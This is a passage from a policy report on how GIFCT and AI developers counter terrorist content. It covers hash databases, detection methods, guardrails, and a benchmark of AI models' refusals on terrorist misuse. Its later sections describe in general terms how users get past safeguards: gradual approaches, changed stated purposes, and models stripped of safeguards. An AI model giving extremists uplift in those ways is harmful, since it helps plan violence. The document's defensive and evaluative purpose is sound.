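Software that recognises logos can find a video carrying a known group's emblem, even if no one has seen the video before. Mellea and Charley G. recommend that governments give file-sharing services updated logos and keyword lists. But journalists and researchers also show these logos, and supporters can leave them out. A logo match is therefore better used to flag an item for review than to delete it.

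Classifiers go further by estimating whether new text, sound or images resemble terrorist content. In 2022, GIFCT sought proposals for a classifier that would take context into account and explain its results. Systems that use machine learning to compare what images depict fall between classifiers and ordinary hashes. *Similarity at scale*, by the technology co-operative Hypha, places these systems at the opposite end of a spectrum from exact matching: they can recognise more heavily altered copies, but cost more to run and match less strictly. They might recognise an AI redrawing that PDQ misses, but they might also match a news photograph of the same event.

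Behavioural signals, such as file names, links, and patterns in how accounts post or move between services, do not depend on the content. They are the most promising response to personalised propaganda, because a sender who gives everyone a different image may still use the same accounts or link to the same archive. But they involve more information about users than a hash does, and an innocent person can visit the same page or share a file with the same name.

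Watermarks and provenance records are meant to show whether AI made an item. A watermark is a signal that a developer builds into a model's output, usually for software to detect. A provenance record is a signed history attached to a file, showing what device or program created the file and how people edited it. The record may disappear when someone takes a screenshot or a platform processes the file, and its absence does not show that the content is genuine. Developers of some models add neither watermarks nor provenance records.

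Watermarks can also be removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that watermarks and labels can help, "but skilled actors can often remove them" (quoted in JD Supra's commentary for businesses, which has the same title). Commenting on a draft from the US standards agency NIST, the Center for Democracy and Technology identified scale, privacy and fairness as recurring concerns about labelling and detecting synthetic content (CDT, 2024). Even a perfect watermark would not show that an item was terrorist content, though it could help a reviewer decide whether apparent attack footage was real.

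GIFCT's 2026 group for members' technical staff, the Signals Community of Practice, is looking at some of these alternatives. It covers audio, web addresses and "user journey mapping" (tracing how people move between services). Charley G. described the aim as "moving beyond hashing". The group will discuss actual threat content, mostly in sessions for companies, with outside experts invited to some.

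Audio analysis could help with AI-made songs and cloned voices, but the group's agenda shows that the gap is closing slowly, three years after Thorley identified it. GIFCT has worked with web addresses for longer. By July 2021, it had helped share about 59,000 of them, mostly through a pilot with the monitoring group SITE Intelligence. Only about 20% related to the three companies taking part, and the rest to other services. By the end of 2022, GIFCT had also completed the technical work to add hashed addresses to the database. Mellea and Charley G. still describe links to file-sharing sites as exceptionally difficult to monitor.

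### The risk of removing too much

Catching more AI-made propaganda would probably require criteria that clearly cover supporters' work, and applying them would involve more difficult judgements. A satirist can use the same image generator as an extremist, a journalist may need to show a propaganda clip, and a video of an atrocity may later be evidence in court. Tech Against Terrorism argues that context often determines whether terrorist material breaks a law or a platform's rules, and gives this as one reason terrorism databases are smaller than those for child sexual abuse material.

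An article in Just Security, a law and policy publication, also criticised the existing criteria, warning that relying on UN lists aimed at al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State would make wrongful removals fall disproportionately on Muslim and Middle Eastern communities. GIFCT acknowledges a bias in counterterrorism generally towards focusing on Islamist extremism, and presents its wider criteria as partly a response. It also commissioned a human rights assessment while working out the expansion, according to GIFCT's *Taxonomy Report 2021* (2021).

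GIFCT's main safeguard is that adding a hash does not automatically remove anything from another platform. Members can dispute an entry, and governments have no access to the database. In 2022, GIFCT asked several members to check random samples of their own hashes. They found no significant quality errors, but found a very small number of wrong labels and a few items that did not meet the criteria. Separately, after feedback from another company, a member removed two hashes of a music video that was neither violent nor explicit.

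These checks are useful but limited. The companies reviewed their own decisions, and in some cases they had already deleted the original, so no one could verify the hash. GIFCT's general policy is to keep such hashes so that members can still recognise the content. An error could therefore remain in the database after the original needed to correct it has been deleted.

The Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies, rights groups and academics, summarises a discussion of similar concerns in *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025). Participants warned that signals such as usernames and web addresses increase the risk of invading people's privacy and misidentifying them, and that smaller platforms have less capacity to review matches. They proposed safeguards including human review of high-risk signals, independent oversight, and a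 way for users to challenge removals. One participant thought that not using these systems would probably pose larger human rights risks, particularly to children.

In 2024, researchers from START, a US terrorism research consortium, led a review of the database with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. They examined the criteria and recommended ways to improve transparency and accuracy. GIFCT promised to implement recommendations throughout 2025 and linked the review's findings to its efforts to remove barriers to member feedback. Its chapter on hash-sharing for 2025 does not list the recommendations it carried out.

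At the end of 2025, members had given feedback on only about 2% of hashes, the same as a year earlier and little more than the 1.6% in 2022. Most of this feedback supports the original decision, but members do not choose at random which hashes to comment on, so GIFCT cannot use it to estimate the error rate across the whole database. If GIFCT widens the criteria to cover more work by supporters, members will face more borderline cases with very little evidence about how often they already get them wrong.

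## What GIFCT asks of AI developers and what it has done with them

Hash-sharing begins after a platform has found an item, but an AI developer can act earlier, when someone asks its model for propaganda or for help with an attack. GIFCT's two 2025 publications on AI describe how developers do this and recommend that developers share more of what they learn.

### Safeguards and their limits

Before release, many developers sort possible misuse into categories, red-team the model, and use the results to improve its safeguards, according to Saltman and Gilmour. A developer can also train the model on extremist material so that it recognises extremists' requests. GIFCT's AI Working Group noted that the quality of red-teaming "varies drastically". The training data is complex and sensitive, and the work can be expensive.

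Once the model is in use, a filter can check each prompt before the model receives it. In Saltman and Gilmour's example, the filter detects violent language and alters the prompt to reduce the risk. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a user who approaches a forbidden subject gradually, so some developers add "contextual guardrails", which take earlier messages into account. The working group warned that misuse often starts with signals that look harmless on their own. But a developer that gives its users more privacy can monitor less of what they do.

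Moderation of outputs resembles what social media companies already do. The developer detects and blocks harmful answers, and users can report those that get through. The working group listed as problems gaps in language and regional coverage, the risk of blocking legitimate speech, and small companies' lack of resources. A model that refuses less often will turn down fewer legitimate requests from historians and journalists, but it may also help more extremists. The group found limited evidence on whether developers currently use too few of these measures or apply them too broadly.

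Companies can also cooperate through joint red-teaming, reviews by outside experts, and arrangements with "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports they take especially seriously. Such cooperation takes sustained effort and raises legal and privacy problems, and few small AI firms take part. Saltman and Gilmour want larger developers to share their categories of harm and successful techniques so that smaller ones can adopt them at less cost.

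Many of the working group's examples are general security tools, such as MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of cyber attackers' techniques, and Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which looks for attempts to get around a model's rules. The group does name two specialists in extremism as outside reviewers, the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism and a research lab at American University. The report offers developers no ready-made test for terrorist misuse.

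These measures do little about models that have no safeguards. The working group listed technical locks to prevent people from modifying a model, but noted that hardware safeguards are mostly untested at scale and that locks may constrain innovation. It also warned that an AI system built for extremists could undermine other companies' precautions, and that mitigation "can rarely prevent determined misuse".

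### Which AI developers take part

While preparing the April 2025 brief, GIFCT held bilateral talks with companies that offer generative AI to the public. Saltman and Gilmour do not name the companies. The brief's account of safeguards draws on these talks, so it is better evidence of what developers say they do than of how well the safeguards work.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined GIFCT later that year. GIFCT's *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025) records that the company sat on a panel about current threats with Dropbox and GIFCT's advisory committee. The discussion covered building safety measures into models' training and monitoring the models after release. The meeting's rules prevented GIFCT from attributing views to particular speakers, so it is unclear what Anthropic proposed.

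GIFCT's members include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which also build AI models. OpenAI was not on GIFCT's list of members in September 2026, and GIFCT did not name it among the participants in its 2025 working groups. Microsoft's membership does not cover OpenAI, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI but not its parent company. OpenAI's absence is a significant gap because ChatGPT features in the Las Vegas, Pirkkala and Tumbler Ridge cases.

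Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot, which all publish models that anyone can download, were not on the list either. GIFCT's AI members are mostly large American companies. The working group worries most about models without safeguards, which often come from elsewhere or from people who have modified a published model.

### What membership means for a model provider

GIFCT's six membership criteria suit a service where people post content for others to see. Some apply easily to a chatbot, but others need reinterpreting.

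| GIFCT's criterion | How it fits a model provider |
|---|---|
| A public ban on terrorist and violent extremist activity | Well: a usage policy can ban it |
| Ways for users to report content and appeal decisions | Partly: a private conversation has no other user to report it, but people can appeal against account bans |
| Interest in new technical tools | Well, if prompt filters and similar tools count |
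| Regular transparency reports with takedown numbers | Poorly: refusals, blocked outputs and banned accounts are the nearest equivalents |
| A human rights commitment that covers content moderation | Well, but it should also cover the monitoring of private conversations |
| Support for civil society's work against extremism | Well |

None of the six criteria requires a company to test a model for terrorist misuse before release, publish the results, or consider what others might do with a model they can download. Unlike an ordinary platform, a developer can influence all of these. GIFCT tailors its advice to each applicant, so it may discuss these matters privately.

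Anthropic is not on the list of hash-sharing members. It could check images and documents that users upload against the hashes, but the hashes would not help it judge a newly written answer. GIFCT's expertise is probably more valuable to Anthropic. GIFCT offers members threat assessments specific to their services and help translating extremist slogans and slurs. In 2025, GNET also wrote members a guide to the keywords, images and memes of an online community that celebrates attackers' videos. A developer could use such material to improve its filters and make its red-team tests more realistic.

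Membership could also help after an attack. If GIFCT declares a Digital Footprint Incident, a developer might learn enough about the attacker's online presence to check whether he had used its model. GIFCT also advertises that membership makes a company more credible with policymakers and users. A member can gain that credibility even if it changes little about its models.

### What became of the December 2025 plans

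In its report, the working group promised a knowledge hub for members as a near-term goal, with research updates, threat indicators and data on past incidents. Members would also develop test scenarios together, so that different developers could run similar tests and compare the results. In the medium term, GIFCT planned to map how people move between platforms, without identifying them, starting with pilots on propaganda and recruitment. The long-term goals included guidance on regulation and red-teaming suited to regions that AI safety work often neglects.

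Members can already use one part of this, the Compass portal. Gilmour demonstrated it to them in November 2025, and it was open by 11 December, according to GIFCT's review of the year, *2025* (2025). GIFCT had therefore largely built the portal by the time it published the plan for a hub. The portal's contents, which include a wiki of attacks and attackers, match the planned library fairly well, but GIFCT's public descriptions of the portal do not mention AI test scenarios.

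GIFCT has also written a new non-disclosure agreement that would let members share signals other than hashes. Its report on 2025 still described its adoption as "anticipated". Mapping users' journeys is on the agenda of the 2026 signals group, but GIFCT has not announced a working system.

GIFCT's account of the November 2026 member forum does not list shared AI tests among the year's milestones. GIFCT may have done some of this work privately, and a year is a short time for an organisation with its budget. But shared tests were part of a near-term goal, and they are what developers would find hardest to get from an ordinary library of extremist material.

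### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism was first to produce a common test, the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, in which about a third of responses gave usable help. It funded the work itself and launched the benchmark at the UN on 1 July 2026. *Guardrails Under Test*, published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, explains the design. Tech Against Terrorism listed about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them on 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and four closed ones. Each test was a single question in English with no follow-up, and the user's stated purpose was harmful, neutral or benign.

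Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses. To judge whether a model gave "uplift", meaning help beyond what a person could easily find online, it had an AI agent run equivalent web searches and compared the results with the model's responses. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, it also considered the answer's accuracy.

The models fully refused in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they began by refusing but then supplied the content. Fifteen of the 27 models went beyond publicly available information at least once on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives, but only about a third of those concerning several other weapons. Safeguards often depended on the user's stated purpose, and two models that no longer had safeguards complied with almost everything.

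Leaving out those two models would raise the rate of full refusals from 57% to about 61%, assuming every model was asked the same number of questions. Even 61% is low for requests that a model should refuse.

Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two Mistral models and the two models without safeguards came last. The exact order means less than these extremes because each model gave only about 90 responses on average. Even with a random sample of questions, a refusal rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The questions were not randomly chosen, and a different selection of topics could change both the ranking and the overall figure.

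Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum because real users can ask follow-up questions. This is reasonable for the tasks it tested, but the results are little evidence about the 125 or so tasks it didn't test. Tech Against Terrorism asks developers to test separately for terrorist misuse before release, to check whether users can get around safeguards by changing their stated purpose, and to train models to refuse requests involving more than the best-known threats. It also offers to build its own list of misuses into developers' testing, so it has an interest in them adopting its approach.

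Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a second benchmark, which the organisation is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation. The two organisations use AI to simulate whole conversations in which someone glorifies attacks or justifies violence over a grievance. These conversations resemble the gradual radicalisation that Varga worries about more closely than single questions can.

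### Should terrorism be a separate risk?

In *Closing the Gap*, an Insight for GNET, Nathan Heath (2026) argues that developers pay too little attention to terrorism as a risk in its own right. He compared the frameworks in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set out the most serious risks from their models, and he says none treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct risk area. In OpenAI's framework, terrorists appear only as people who might seek chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

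The developers do address extremism elsewhere. Heath reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's safety tests, includes extremism as a category of forbidden content. Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention it as a red-teaming scenario. He found no similar language in Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic do not define extremism in these cards, which makes their tests hard to compare. All three companies ban terrorist uses of their products.

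Heath red-teams for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a start-up that applies red-teaming results to governance. He therefore knows the field and has a commercial interest in the additional red-teaming he recommends, though he is also criticising two of his clients.

Others share his concern. *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), an opinion article in Breaking Defense, warns that the US government and AI industry could miss more likely attacks by concentrating on engineered plagues and nuclear bombs. *Guardrails Under Test* notes that the US government's testing agreements with major developers cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and include terrorism only when it falls into one of these categories.

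There is a good case for continuing without a separate category for terrorism. Terrorism is defined partly by motive, while a model's ability to help make a weapon is dangerous whoever uses it. A separate category could duplicate existing tests and would require companies to agree on a contested definition of terrorism. Saltman and Gilmour themselves called for research on how differing definitions affect AI safety. Frameworks for catastrophic risk also need fairly high thresholds, and much of what extremists do with AI, such as making memes, would fall far below them.

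The benchmark partly supports each side. Claude was among the safest models even though, by Heath's account, Anthropic's framework has no separate terrorism category, so a developer can do comparatively well without one. But the models' uneven refusals suggest that general safety work can miss requests a terrorism specialist would think to test. Developers could fix this without rewriting their frameworks by testing every major model for terrorist misuse and publishing the results in its system card.

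Heath's more ambitious proposal is a channel, possibly within GIFCT, for sharing signs that terrorists are misusing AI models. Platforms, developers and governments would send in information, specialists would check it, and the channel would pass the results to those who need them. It would cover patterns of misuse and ways of getting around safeguards, which hashes cannot describe. Heath also suggests that GIFCT's Red Team Working Group could help run regular exercises, but none of GIFCT's three groups for 2026 is devoted to red-teaming.

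Child protection offers a precedent in Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme through which companies share signals about the sexual exploitation of children online. Five more companies joined in 2025, three of them financial institutions, according to the Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review*. Lantern shows that companies will share more than hashes, though they agree more readily on what counts as child abuse than on what counts as extremism.

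The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI co-founded, could also host an information-sharing channel. It already has workstreams on information-sharing, biology and cybersecurity, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). GIFCT knows more about terrorism, but without OpenAI its channel would lack one of the most important sources of information.

The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* reports that Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed an AI threat fusion centre because intelligence agencies, companies and researchers each have only some of the relevant information. An article in War on the Rocks also argues that governments should share security intelligence with AI developers. A government-backed centre might have better intelligence than GIFCT, but users would have more reason to fear that their conversations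 could be passed to the government.

To protect privacy, such a channel should start with descriptions of weaknesses in models. A developer can describe a weakness without revealing who found it, and other developers can then check their own models for it. Sharing usernames or prompts is riskier because novelists and terrorism researchers also ask chatbots about violence, and a company that saw only part of a conversation would find it hard to tell them from extremists. Even descriptions of weaknesses could help attackers if they leaked, so GIFCT should share them only with members that build or run models.
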